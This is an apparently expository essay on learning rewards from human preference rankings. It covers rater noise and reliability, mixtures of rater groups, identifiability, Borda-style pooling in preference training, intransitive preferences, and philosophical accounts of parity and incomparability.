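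The pairs with a known answer are mostly the easy ones. Nearly everyone prefers a robot that reaches its destination to one that falls into a canal, so choosing correctly on that pair suggests that an expert was paying attention, but not that they can judge between two decent runs. On harder pairs, the "known" answer may just be the researcher's own preference, which makes the test circular again.

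A researcher can check an expert's credentials before seeing any rankings, but credentials apply only to some aspects of a run. For example, a robotics engineer may know which movements wear out the motors but have no special insight into what frightens pedestrians.

Test-retest agreement comes closest to separating noise from a difference in values. Of the two raters with an estimated accuracy of 70%, the one with different values would repeat every answer. The one who errs at random would repeat only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them, if the two rounds are independent. A high repeat rate shows that noise can't explain the dissent, but the dissent may still be unfounded. The rater who thinks that rank 1 means "worst" will also repeat every answer, as will one who always prefers the smoother-looking video. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask the raters for their reasons.

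### Lay raters and recorded behaviour

Whether experts judge recordings differently from lay people is an empirical question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite an earlier study of language models in which crowd workers often disagreed with the researchers. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested lay raters on recorded behaviour, but compared them with a formula instead of human experts. For each pair of clips of a simulated walker, fifty people chose the better example of standing, walking or running. The formula picked the clip with the higher total reward. The majority's choice usually matched the formula's, most often for walking and least often for standing.

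Agents trained on the crowd's answers did about as well as agents trained on the formula's until the last round of feedback, 190,000 steps into a 500,000-step training run, and then fell behind. Relative to an agent trained directly on the reward, they earned 61% as much for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running, while the formula's agents earned 96%, 91% and 60%. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find the comparisons harder once all the clips look nearly right. Noise models that depend on the utility gap also predict this. If so, a reliability estimate from early clips can be too optimistic for later ones. But in the last rounds, agreement between the crowd and the formula fell only for walking. It rose slightly for standing, where the crowd's agents fell furthest behind.

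The first round is the fairest comparison because the crowd's answers and the formula's answers covered the same clips. Agents trained briefly on the crowd's answers earned more reward on all three tasks than those trained on the formula's answers (87% against 69% for walking). The crowd's answers therefore produced better agents as measured by the formula, even though they sometimes contradicted it. Keeping only the pairs on which the fifty people largely agreed did not help much.

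## Groups of experts with different utility functions

Reliability weights make sense only if all the raters are judging by the same utility function. Suppose a panel has two camps. Four raters care about speed and rank the robot's runs A, B, C, D, E. Two care about distance from pedestrians and rank them E, D, C, B, A. The rank sums for A through E are 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, so W is 40/360, or 0.11. That is lower than the 0.17 that six raters ranking at random would average, even though W is 1 within each camp.

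All the pairwise correlations between these raters are either 1 or −1, although we would conclude from W alone that the raters have nothing in common. If the other five raters had ranked at random, the chance that each would give either the first rater's order or its exact reverse would be (2/120)⁵, or about one in 780 million.

A noise model with a single utility function fits this panel badly. The best-fitting Plackett–Luce model ranks B narrowly first, although no one on the panel does. In that model, a choice between the last two runs is stronger evidence than the order of two runs near the top of a longer list. The distance camp's preference for B when only A and B remain therefore outweighs the four raters who put A just ahead of B. The model assigns a probability of 5% to the speed camp's order and less than 0.1% to the distance camp's order.

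### Fitting a mixture

A mixture model assumes that raters fall into groups, each with its own utility function. If group g makes up a share α_g of the raters, then

P(ranking) = Σ α_g P_g(ranking),

where P_g is the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking under that group's utilities. Nobody records which group a rater belongs to, so the researcher has to estimate the groups and their utilities together.

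The usual method is expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. Starting from a guess at the shares and utilities, it first computes the probability that each ranking came from each group, which is α_g P_g(ranking) divided by the sum of this product over all groups. It then re-estimates each group's share as the average of that group's probabilities across rankings, and its utilities by fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings, each weighted by its probability of coming from that group.

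Suppose the current guess has two equally large groups with opposite orders, A to E and E to A, and a utility gap of 1 between neighbours. The ranking A, B, C, D, E then belongs to the first group with a probability above 99.99%. The ranking C, A, E, D, B agrees with each group on five of the ten pairs. It belongs to the first group with a probability of 31% and to the second with 69%, and the next step uses these probabilities as its weights in the two groups. The final estimates can depend on the initial guess, so it is worth trying several.

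### Learning two reward functions from rankings

Myers and colleagues developed their method with a task in which a robot arm puts a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so something may fall off. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf is best, and a robot that learns a single reward function from all of these people is likely to fail.

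Myers and colleagues considered learning a separate reward function for each person, but that would need more data and wouldn't help with a driver who is usually timid but becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Their model therefore assumes that each ranking comes from one of the groups at random, regardless of who gave it. A group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the robot's speed and the target shelf, so the method learns only a few weights per group instead of a utility for every trajectory.

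Ranking takes people time, so the method looks for a set of trajectories whose ranking would give the most information about the weights and shares. A set is informative when the plausible reward functions predict different rankings of it, each with some confidence. To score a set, the computer draws 100 plausible parameter settings and simulates a ranking from each. It then measures how much better each setting predicts the ranking simulated from it than the settings do on average. There are too many sets to score them all, so the computer starts with one set and searches by swapping one trajectory at a time.

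In a simulation with two groups, the typical error of a model with one reward function stayed about the same over 15 rankings, while the error of a two-group model fell. Myers and colleagues then ran two online studies in which people ranked six trajectories at a time. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft game, 24 participants were told with each set either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The researchers chose between these instructions at random, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the algorithm had no data on which one a participant had received. In the other study, 26 participants worked in pairs with 351 videos of a real Fetch robot placing the banana. They followed their own preferences about shelves, and the algorithm had no data on which member of the pair had answered.

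Each LunarLander participant and each robot pair ranked 15 sets chosen by the algorithm, 15 random sets, and 10 more for evaluation. The chosen sets led to significantly faster learning in both studies. In LunarLander, 9 or 10 rankings of chosen sets gave the same accuracy as all 15 rankings of random sets, a reduction of about 35%. For the robot, the reduction was about 10%, and both methods did about equally well by the end.

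These studies provide better evidence about how to choose queries than about whether groups exist, because they mainly compared two ways of choosing sets. In LunarLander, the instructions created the two groups. Later work has extended the approach to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden preference types by expectation-maximization and train a separate policy for each type.

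### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

In the two-camp panel, two thirds of the raters prefer A to B. With only anonymous pairwise answers, a researcher couldn't distinguish this panel from one whose raters all have the same utility function and each choose A two times in three. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that without further assumptions, anonymous forced choices between two items determine only the overall percentage. An even split could also come from raters who consider neither item better and pick one because they have to.

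More pairs help if the researcher assumes a particular noise model. Comparing n trajectories gives n(n − 1)/2 percentages, one for each pair. A Bradley–Terry mixture with two groups has 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 utilities for each group (with one trajectory fixed at zero) and one share. Four trajectories give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, which is too few, but five give 10 for 9. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that such a mixture is generically identifiable with at least five items. The exact percentages then determine both groups' utilities and shares, except in special cases that have probability zero if the parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution. A theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that such exceptions exist however many items the raters compare.

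In practice, pairwise comparisons are a weak basis for finding groups. A researcher never has exact percentages, and the proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right within each group. Suppose the two camps have exactly opposite utilities. With Δ for the speed camp's utility gap between X and Y, the proportion of answers that favour X is

⅔ σ(Δ) + ⅓ σ(−Δ).

This is also the Crowd-BT formula for a single group whose members reverse their answers a third of the time, so a researcher could not use anonymous pairwise data to distinguish two camps from one careless group, however much data they collected.

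### What longer rankings add

A ranking contains several comparisons by the same rater, so it can show which preferences occur together. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives a small example. In one panel, half the raters rank four items A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second panel, the halves rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first panel, but prefer D to C in the second. No set of three items contains both pairs, so rankings of three or fewer items have the same distribution in both panels, whereas a single ranking of all four is enough to identify the panel.

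Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, give a general condition. A mixture of k groups that rank m items is generically identifiable if m is at least 6 and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The number of groups this allows grows quickly with the length of the rankings:

| Trajectories per ranking | Groups allowed |
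|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6 |
| 10 or 11 | 24 |

Myers and colleagues relied on this condition when they asked for rankings of six items. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and colleagues also prove that four items are enough for two groups, without exceptions. If m ≤ 2k − 1, which for three groups means five items or fewer, the rankings cannot distinguish some mixtures.

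Researchers can easily overlook this limit. Zhao and colleagues point to a well-known analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election data set with five candidates. This case falls within the range where exceptions exist, and it doesn't meet the sufficient condition. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, though nobody has shown that one does.

Long rankings are tiring to produce, so Li and colleagues lengthen short ones. Their method generates extra language model responses and places them, in no particular order, below the ones the annotator ranked. According to a separate scoring model, more than 81% of the extra responses belonged below the existing ones. On average, the whole method improved clustering accuracy by 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% over simpler models, but tripling the length of the rankings gained only 4.6% over fitting the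 original ones.

The padding probably does not solve the identifiability problem. The proof covers rankings in which any response could end up near the top. In the padded data, the extra responses are always placed at the bottom, so their positions contain no information about how the groups differ. Adding recordings of an untrained robot to the bottom of every expert's list would have the same weakness.

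### Knowing who gave each answer

When each answer carries its rater's identity, even pairwise comparisons can reveal groups. Suppose half of a large panel prefers A to B and C to D, the other half prefers the reverse, and all the utility gaps are 2. Anonymous answers split evenly on both pairs, as they would if everyone found A as good as B and C as good as D. Linking the answers by rater shows that raters who choose A over B also choose C over D 79% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no groups.

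Knowing who gave each answer also makes it possible to tell the two camps from the careless group, because careless raters reverse a third of their answers at random, whereas members of the distance camp reverse answers consistently. Saravanan and colleagues show that, for a single pair, asking the same people again would be enough to measure how much of the disagreement is persistent.

A researcher with enough answers from each person may not need groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes methods that learn a small set of basic reward functions and represent each person by a weight on each function. A person who cares equally about speed and distance then falls between the two camps. In a study that Freedman cites, ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights once the basic functions were known. These methods still assume that the basic functions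 cover what the new person cares about.

### How many groups?

Adding groups to a model either improves its fit to the data at hand or leaves it unchanged. Suppose six raters rank five runs at random. A model with a separate group for each rater can give every observed ranking a probability of one in six, compared with one in 120 for a model that treats all orders as equally likely. The six-group model fits far better, even though the data contain no real groups.

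A researcher can guard against this with held-out likelihood, by fitting the model to some of the rankings and computing the probability it gives to the rest. If we leave out one of the six random raters, the five groups fitted to the others give the missing ranking a probability near zero, unless it matches one of the other five. In the two-camp panel, a two-group model with very consistent groups gives the missing ranking a 60% probability if the missing rater is from the speed camp and 20% if the rater is from the distance camp. To predict how new experts will judge, a researcher should leave out whole raters, not just some of each rater's answers.

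Held-out likelihood is better at showing that one group is too few than at finding the exact number. Myers and colleagues suggest finding the true number by fitting models with different numbers of groups. But when they simulated five groups and fitted models with one, three, five or seven, only the one-group model predicted new rankings significantly worse. Their rankings had six items, for which the theorem covers only two groups, so it isn't surprising that the number couldn't be determined from the data.

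It also helps to check whether the groups remain after small changes to the data. In the four-rater robot panel, raters 1 and 2 preferred B to C and raters 3 and 4 preferred C to B, which might suggest two groups. If we leave out run C, raters 2, 3 and 4 each differ from rater 1 on one pair and from each other on two pairs, so the apparent groups disappear. With a larger panel, a researcher can refit the model to many random samples of raters and count how often it puts the same two raters in the same group.

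Noise easily produces convincing groups because a panel can be divided in so many ways. Four raters can form two groups in 7 ways, ten raters in 511, and twenty in 524,287. A fitting method in effect searches these divisions for the one that fits best. The usual chi-square test for an extra parameter doesn't apply to mixtures, because a two-group model can reduce to one group in more than one way. Instead, a researcher can simulate many panels from the fitted one-group model, fit two groups to each, and see how often the fit improves as much as it did on the real data.

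### What happens when groups are pooled

Many researchers skip these steps and fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons. Freedman reports that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that the standard method of training language models on human preferences then combines the preferences by Borda count. In a Borda count, a trajectory gets one point each time a rater places another trajectory below it. If every rater ranks all the trajectories, the trajectory with the most points has the lowest rank sum.

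In the Bradley–Terry model, when every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting utilities make each trajectory's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Predicted wins increase with utility, so the trajectory that wins most often gets the highest utility, regardless of which raters preferred it.

Suppose three raters care about speed and rank three runs A, B, C, while two care about distance and rank them B, C, A. If a run gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B comes first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same comparisons predicts that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, but only 40% of them do. Without C, A would beat B by three to two, so adding C changes which of them comes out ahead, even though every rater prefers B to C.

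*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example of the same reversal for a method that trains language models directly on pairwise preferences. In another of its examples, 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. This response has a utility of 1 for the first group and −10 for the second, while the alternative has a utility of 0.5 for both. The offensive response has the lower average utility (−0.1 against 0.5), but it wins the Borda count because 56% of noisy answers favour it.

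### A fair compromise or a utility nobody holds

Choosing B in the three-run example is defensible. The speed camp ranks B second, and the distance camp ranks B first and A last. If one robot has to serve both camps, B is a sensible compromise, even though no rater holds the pooled utility.

The strongest argument for a pooled utility is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a group and each of its members have preferences over gambles that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The indifference condition means that the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the members' utilities for it. All these utilities are averages over the possible outcomes,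 so the dependence must be linear. A group that meets these conditions will usually have a utility function that none of its members has.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify the Borda count, however. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, the comparison between A and B depends only on how much each rater values A and B, so adding C can't reverse it, as it can in the Borda count. The theorem also needs utilities that measure how much better one run is than another, which rankings don't provide. Even with such utilities, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to decide how to compare one rater's gains with another's losses. Multiplying one rater's utilities by ten changes none of that rater's preferences, but it makes the rater count ten times as much in an unweighted sum.

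Two of the theorem's assumptions can also be disputed. It assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each gamble, but the raters in the canal example disagreed about how often the robot would fall in. And the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer tossing a coin between two members' favourite outcomes to simply choosing one of them. A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because it never values a coin toss above both of its outcomes. A robot that alternated between fast and careful runs could seem fairer to the two camps than one that always favoured the same camp.

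The case against pooling is stronger when the researcher wants to measure what experts consider good performance. The pooled order B, A, C matches neither camp's ranking, so it would be a mistake to present it as the experts' utility function. Freedman argues that the aggregation should be explicit when a decision affects everyone. Her method learns a separate reward function for each person and combines their rankings by a voting rule that others can inspect and change. The choice of rule matters even in the three-run example, where B wins the Borda count but A wins a vote on first choices and beats both B and C in pairwise majority votes.

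## When no utility function fits the rankings

The speed camp and the distance camp each had a utility function, but sometimes no utility function fits even a single rater's rankings. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two trajectories, the rater finds one better or both equally good. They are transitive if a rater who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.

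Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers satisfies them. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The conditions are also sufficient. Let u(X) be the number of trajectories that X is at least as good as, counting X itself. If X is better than Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as. X's count also includes X, which Y's doesn't, so X gets the higher number. Equally good trajectories get the same number.

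Some utility function fits any complete ranking, so a form that asks for a complete ranking hides failures of either condition. Five trajectories make ten pairs, so comparing each pair separately, without ties, can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, and only 120 of these match a ranking. A rater whose preferences follow one of the other 904 patterns has to change at least one answer to fill in the form. To detect cycles or incomparability, a researcher has to ask about each pair separately and offer a "cannot compare" button as well as an "equally good" one.

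### Cycles in one rater's answers

Suppose rater 1 from the robot panel, who ranked the runs A, B, C, D, E, now compares them two at a time. The answers match the ranking except that rater 1 prefers C to A. The runs A, B and C now form a cycle, or what Kendall and Babington Smith called a circular triad. In 1940 they proposed a measure of how far one rater's comparisons are from a ranking, the coefficient of consistence:

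ζ = 1 − d / d_max,

where d is the number of circular triads and d_max is the largest number possible. For n trajectories, d_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five trajectories it is 5.

We can count the cycles from each trajectory's wins, without inspecting every triad. If three trajectories don't form a cycle, one of them beats the other two, so a trajectory with w wins is the best member of w(w − 1)/2 such triads. In the example, A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none, which gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 triads without a cycle. The remaining one of the ten triads is a cycle, so d = 1 and ζ = 0.8.

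A rater who tosses a coin for every pair gets a cycle in a quarter of the triads. The average ζ is then 3/(n + 1) for an odd number of trajectories, which is 0.5 for five. With so few runs, coin tosses often look fairly consistent:

| Circular triads among five runs | ζ | Share of coin-tossing raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 27% |
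| 5 | 0.0 | 2% |

So even a perfect score on five runs is weak evidence that the rater has an order in mind. With seven runs, only about 0.2% of raters who chose by coin toss would avoid cycles.

The coefficient also depends on which answer is reversed. If rater 1 had reversed the answer on A and E instead of A and C, there would be three cycles, because A, E and any one of the other runs would form a cycle, and ζ would fall to 0.4. Reversing the answer on A and B would produce no cycle, just a different ranking. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarks that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only reasons of simplicity and convenience for counting triads. His own measure is the smallest number of answers that must be reversed to get a ranking. That number is one whether rater 1 reversed the answer on A and C or on A and E, which is more sensible if we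 think of cycles as slips.

Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, considers the circular triad and two inconsistent patterns that involve ties. In one, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z. In the other, X ties with Y, but X beats Z and Z beats Y. At most two of the four triads among four trajectories can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be when ties are allowed, for example if A beats B, C beats D and every other pair ties. The original formula would then give a ζ of −1, so Kułakowski works out new maximums for the number of inconsistent triads.

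The first of these patterns can arise even when a utility function describes the rater's preferences. Suppose a rater prefers earlier arrival but doesn't notice differences of less than 30 seconds. If three runs arrive 20 seconds apart, the rater will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but will rank the first above the third because they are 40 seconds apart. Arrival time is still a good utility function for this rater, who can't see small differences in it.

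Circular triads can be slips too, and the noise models from earlier would produce some. But other cycles come from a consistent rule, and the rater would repeat them. Suppose a rater compares runs on speed, distance from pedestrians and smoothness, and prefers whichever run wins on two of the three. From best to worst, the runs rank A, B, C on speed, then B, C, A on distance, and C, A, B on smoothness. The rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A while applying the rule correctly.

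A cycle can also arise with only two criteria, if a rater gives large differences more than proportional weight. Suppose A takes 10 minutes and keeps 1.0 metre from pedestrians, B takes 11 minutes and keeps 1.3 metres, and C takes 12 minutes and keeps 1.6 metres. The rater subtracts one point for each extra minute and adds eight points times the square of the extra distance in metres. Going from A to B, or from B to C, gains 0.72 points for distance and loses 1 for time, so the rater prefers A to B and B to C. Going from A to C gains 2.88 points and loses 2, so the rater prefers C to A.

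Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, using non-linear utilities for differences of this kind. The traditional reply is that someone with cyclic preferences would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up poorer with the run they started with. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* lists immunity to such schemes as an advantage of utility functions. This is a good reason for an agent that acts on its preferences to avoid cycles, but it is not evidence that the preferences of a person who judges recordings are free of them.

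### Splitting comparisons into an order and a remainder

If raters also indicate how much better one run is than another, a researcher can measure how much of their answers a utility function explains. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this with a tool from geometry, the Hodge decomposition. It splits a set of comparisons into differences between utilities and a remainder made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

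Suppose a rater says that run A is better than B by 5 points, B is better than C by 4, and A is better than C by 3. These rankings contain no cycle, but the margins are inconsistent, because the first two imply that A is better than C by 9. When every pair has been compared, the best-fitting utility of a run is the sum of its margins over the others, divided by the number of runs. This gives (5 + 3)/3 = 2.67 for A, (−5 + 4)/3 = −0.33 for B, and (−3 − 4)/3 = −2.33 for C. These utilities put A ahead of B by 3, B ahead of C by 2, and A ahead of C by 5. Subtracting these differences from the rater's margins leaves a pure cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A by 2 points each.

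The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. The squared margins total 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. The utility function accounts for 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 of that, and the cycle for the other 12. Jiang and colleagues call the cycle's share the cyclicity ratio. Here it is 12/50, or 0.24.

If the rater says only which run is better, we can score each preference as 1 point, but then even a perfect ranking leaves a remainder. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2, but the scale stops at 1. The cyclicity ratio is 0.2 for a perfect ranking of five runs and 0.36 for rater 1's answers, which contain one cycle. When the rater compares every pair this way, the decomposition gives no information beyond the coefficient of consistence, ζ. For an odd number of runs n, the share that the utility explains is always ζ × 2(n + 1)/(3n), which for rater 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

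The decomposition is more useful when comparisons are missing. Suppose a rater compares six runs only in a ring and prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. No three of these runs have all been compared with each other, so there are no circular triads to count, yet no utility function fits. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the remainder again. The local part consists of cycles among three runs, and the part they call harmonic consists of longer loops like this ring. When the remainder is mostly local, the order of runs close together in the ranking is unreliable, but a run near the top is still better than one near the bottom. Rater 1's answers are like this, since A, B and C form a cycle but all three clearly beat D and E.

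They tried the method on six films, comparing pairs of ratings that a Netflix customer gave in the same month. When they scored each comparison only by which film was rated higher, the cyclicity ratio was 0.30, the lowest of the scoring methods they tried. Most of the inconsistency came from one pair of films, *Witness* and *October Sky*. In two triads with that pair, the cyclic part was about four times as large as the gap between the two films in the fitted ranking. Their order also changed with the scoring method. The final ranking alone gives no reason to distrust that pair more than any other.

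### Whether to extract the best-fitting utility

On the web forum LessWrong, Jan, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, described a small experiment in which he trained a neural network to assign numbers to the items in a list, using only pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula. The network found the right order when the comparisons were consistent, and still did when 10% of them were random. He then made the comparisons in one part of the list non-transitive, so that they formed a loop. The network still found roughly the right order, but gave the items near the loop numbers that were closer together. Jan found this encouraging, because items that people can't reliably tell apart may well have similar utilities.

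That interpretation fits a confused rater but not one whose preferences form a stable cycle. If a rater always prefers run A to B, B to C, and C to A, each run wins one comparison and loses one, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utilities are equal. They are also equal for a rater who always chooses by coin toss, so the model gives both raters a 50% chance of preferring A to B, even though the first rater always does.

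In the discussion under the post, one reader pointed out that some utility function always fits best, however inconsistent the preferences are, so the method always gives an answer. The same reader doubted that this was the right answer to extract from highly inconsistent people, and suggested that an AI might instead point out the inconsistencies and ask people to resolve them. Jan proposed checking whether the fitted utility function predicts choices better than a coin flip. This would catch a rater who answers at random, but not much else. For rater 1, a utility function that treats A, B and C as equal still predicts the other seven comparisons correctly, so it easily beats a coin flip even though no utility function fits the three remaining answers.

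Another reader compared two ways of repairing a cycle. Under the Hodge decomposition, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should regard the three as equally good. The other approach is to reverse as few answers as possible, which keeps nine of rater 1's ten answers but overrules a preference that is no weaker than the others. Reversing any one of the three answers would break the cycle, so the result isn't unique. *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* reports the same problem with an algorithm for this kind of repair. Finding the smallest number of reversals is also very slow for long lists, whereas the Hodge decomposition needs only a least-squares fit.

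*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) offers a more cautious method, meant for cycles that result from mistakes. It keeps a preference for X over Y only if X does at least as well as Y against every other option. For rater 1, it ranks A, B and C above D, and D above E, but leaves A, B and C unordered. This seems the most accurate summary of rater 1's answers, but it doesn't help a robot that has to choose among A, B and C.

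Researchers can also give up the single utility. In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) learn a function of both items in a comparison, which can predict that C will beat A even though A beats B and B beats C. They report that their experiments support the conjecture that violations of rankability are ubiquitous in real preference data. If so, a best-fitting utility may be fine for training a robot that only needs to avoid D and E, but a paper that presents it as the experts' own utility function should report how large the remainder was.

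### Majorities that run in a circle

Pooled rankings may contain a cycle even if no expert's own preferences do. Suppose three experts rank runs A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each run gets one first, one second and one third place, so every rank sum is 6 and W is 0. Two experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each expert's preferences are transitive and can be represented by a utility function. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this paradox.

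You can't tell from W whether there is a majority cycle. Two raters with opposite rankings also have a W of 0, but their votes tie on every pair, so there is no cycle. If the three experts all add D and then E to the bottom of their lists, the rank sums become 6, 6, 6, 12 and 15. W rises to 72/90 = 0.8, but the cycle at the top remains, so the high W doesn't help identify the best run.

Researchers can't tell from vote totals alone whether individual experts have cyclic preferences or the cycle appears only when their votes are pooled. If two experts each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third has the reverse preferences, the totals are two to one for A over B, B over C and C over A. Three experts who each have a utility function can produce the same totals. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to compute ζ for each expert before pooling.

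Choosing a better voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no rule can always produce a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and decide each pair only from how voters order that pair, unless it copies one voter. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, blames the treatment of each pair as a separate task, because the aims of these tasks may be incompatible with the aim of the whole. Rank sums use whole rankings, so they avoid the majority cycle and tie the three runs. But adding a run can reverse the order of two others, as in the earlier example of the speed and distance camps.

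A majority cycle shows that the majority has no consistent order. This may happen simply because the experts have different utilities, so it is not evidence that any individual expert lacks a utility function.

### The small-improvement test

Completeness can fail even if there are no cycles. Suppose the fast run F takes 8 minutes and passes three pedestrians closely, while the slow run S takes 14 minutes and passes none closely. An expert says that neither is better. To test whether this means they are equally good, we can show the expert F+, which is the same as F except that it takes 7 minutes. F+ is clearly better than F. If F and S were equally good, F+ would also have to be better than S, because u(F+) > u(F) = u(S). If the expert still says that neither F+ nor S is better, then F and S were not equally good.

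The improvement has to be large enough for the expert to notice when comparing F+ with F directly. Otherwise, the result may be due to the same kind of threshold as with the runs that arrived 20 seconds apart. If the form has no "cannot compare" button, the expert will probably answer "equally good" both when comparing F with S and when comparing F+ with S. Kułakowski's method then counts F, F+ and S as an inconsistent triad, so a careful expert looks confused.

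People sometimes call values incommensurable in a different sense, when any amount of one outweighs any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites the philosopher James Griffin on this relation, called "trumping". An expert who thinks no saving of time can make up for an injury can still rank every run, first by number of injuries and then by time. A utility function can represent that ranking for a finite set of runs.

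### Parity, vagueness or several utilities

Philosophers disagree about how F and S are related. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par".

Chang needs a second argument to show that such items are comparable at all. In the robot example, it starts with a run that passes three pedestrians closely and takes 20 minutes. This run is slower and riskier than S, so it is worse, and therefore comparable with S. Making the run one second faster is a small change in a single respect, and Chang claims that such a change can't make two comparable things incomparable. After 720 such changes, the run takes 8 minutes and is identical to F, so F must be comparable with S. By the small-improvement test, F and S aren't equally good, and the expert finds neither better,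 which leaves only parity.

This resembles the ancient argument that a heap of sand remains a heap when it loses one grain, so a single grain must be a heap too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the argument for parity is a puzzle of this kind. If "comparable" is vague, each step can look harmless even though the conclusion is false. *Parity and Comparability* makes the related objection that the principle about small changes leaves so little room for incomparability that Chang may be assuming what she wants to prove. Someone who believes that F and S are incomparable would have no reason to accept the principle for all 720 steps.

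John Broome's explanation is vagueness. He keeps one item fixed as a standard and lines up versions of the other from worst to best. With S as the standard, a run with three close passes is clearly worse if it takes 20 minutes and would be clearly better if it took 2. The hard cases lie in a zone between those times. In Broome's view, it is indeterminate whether a run in that zone is better than S, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with little hair is bald. He argues that because the edges of the zone are vague, it cannot contain true incomparability.

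*Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on that argument and presents a model in which both can exist. Chang replies that the hardest cases aren't borderline cases of a vague word. We can settle a borderline case by decree, such as whether a man counts as bald, and nothing important remains open. It would be odd to settle by decree whether a robot should accept three close passes to save six minutes.

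A researcher can't tell from an expert's answers which of these views is right, because all of them predict hesitation in the same zone. If Broome is right, the researcher can draw a line somewhere in that zone to make a vague standard precise, but if Chang is right, any such line misrepresents the expert, because no real boundary separates the runs there.

Economists usually avoid the question by using several utility functions at once. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles that satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except completeness. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

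Suppose the expert thinks that a close pass is as bad as a delay of somewhere between 1 and 3 minutes, but can't be more precise. F is then equivalent to a run of between 8 + 3 = 11 and 8 + 9 = 17 minutes with no close passes, and S to one of 14 minutes. F is better under some functions in the set and S is better under others, so the two are incomparable. F+ is equivalent to between 10 and 16 minutes, so it is also incomparable with S. A run with three close passes would have to take less than 5 minutes to be better than S under every function, and more than 11 to be worse under every function. This 6-minute range shows how imprecise the expert's trade-off is. A single utility function would require an exact trade-off, such as 2 minutes, and readers could not see that imprecision.

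A set of utility functions has sharp boundaries, as if the expert were sure that a close pass is not worth 3 minutes and 1 second, which is no more believable than a single exact value. The set also represents parity, vagueness and incomparability in the same way, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the difference is important. It can't represent cycles, because if every function puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C. And the robot still has to take one route when the functions disagree. Averaging the functions would settle the choice, but the average is itself a single utility function, which the expert doesn't have.

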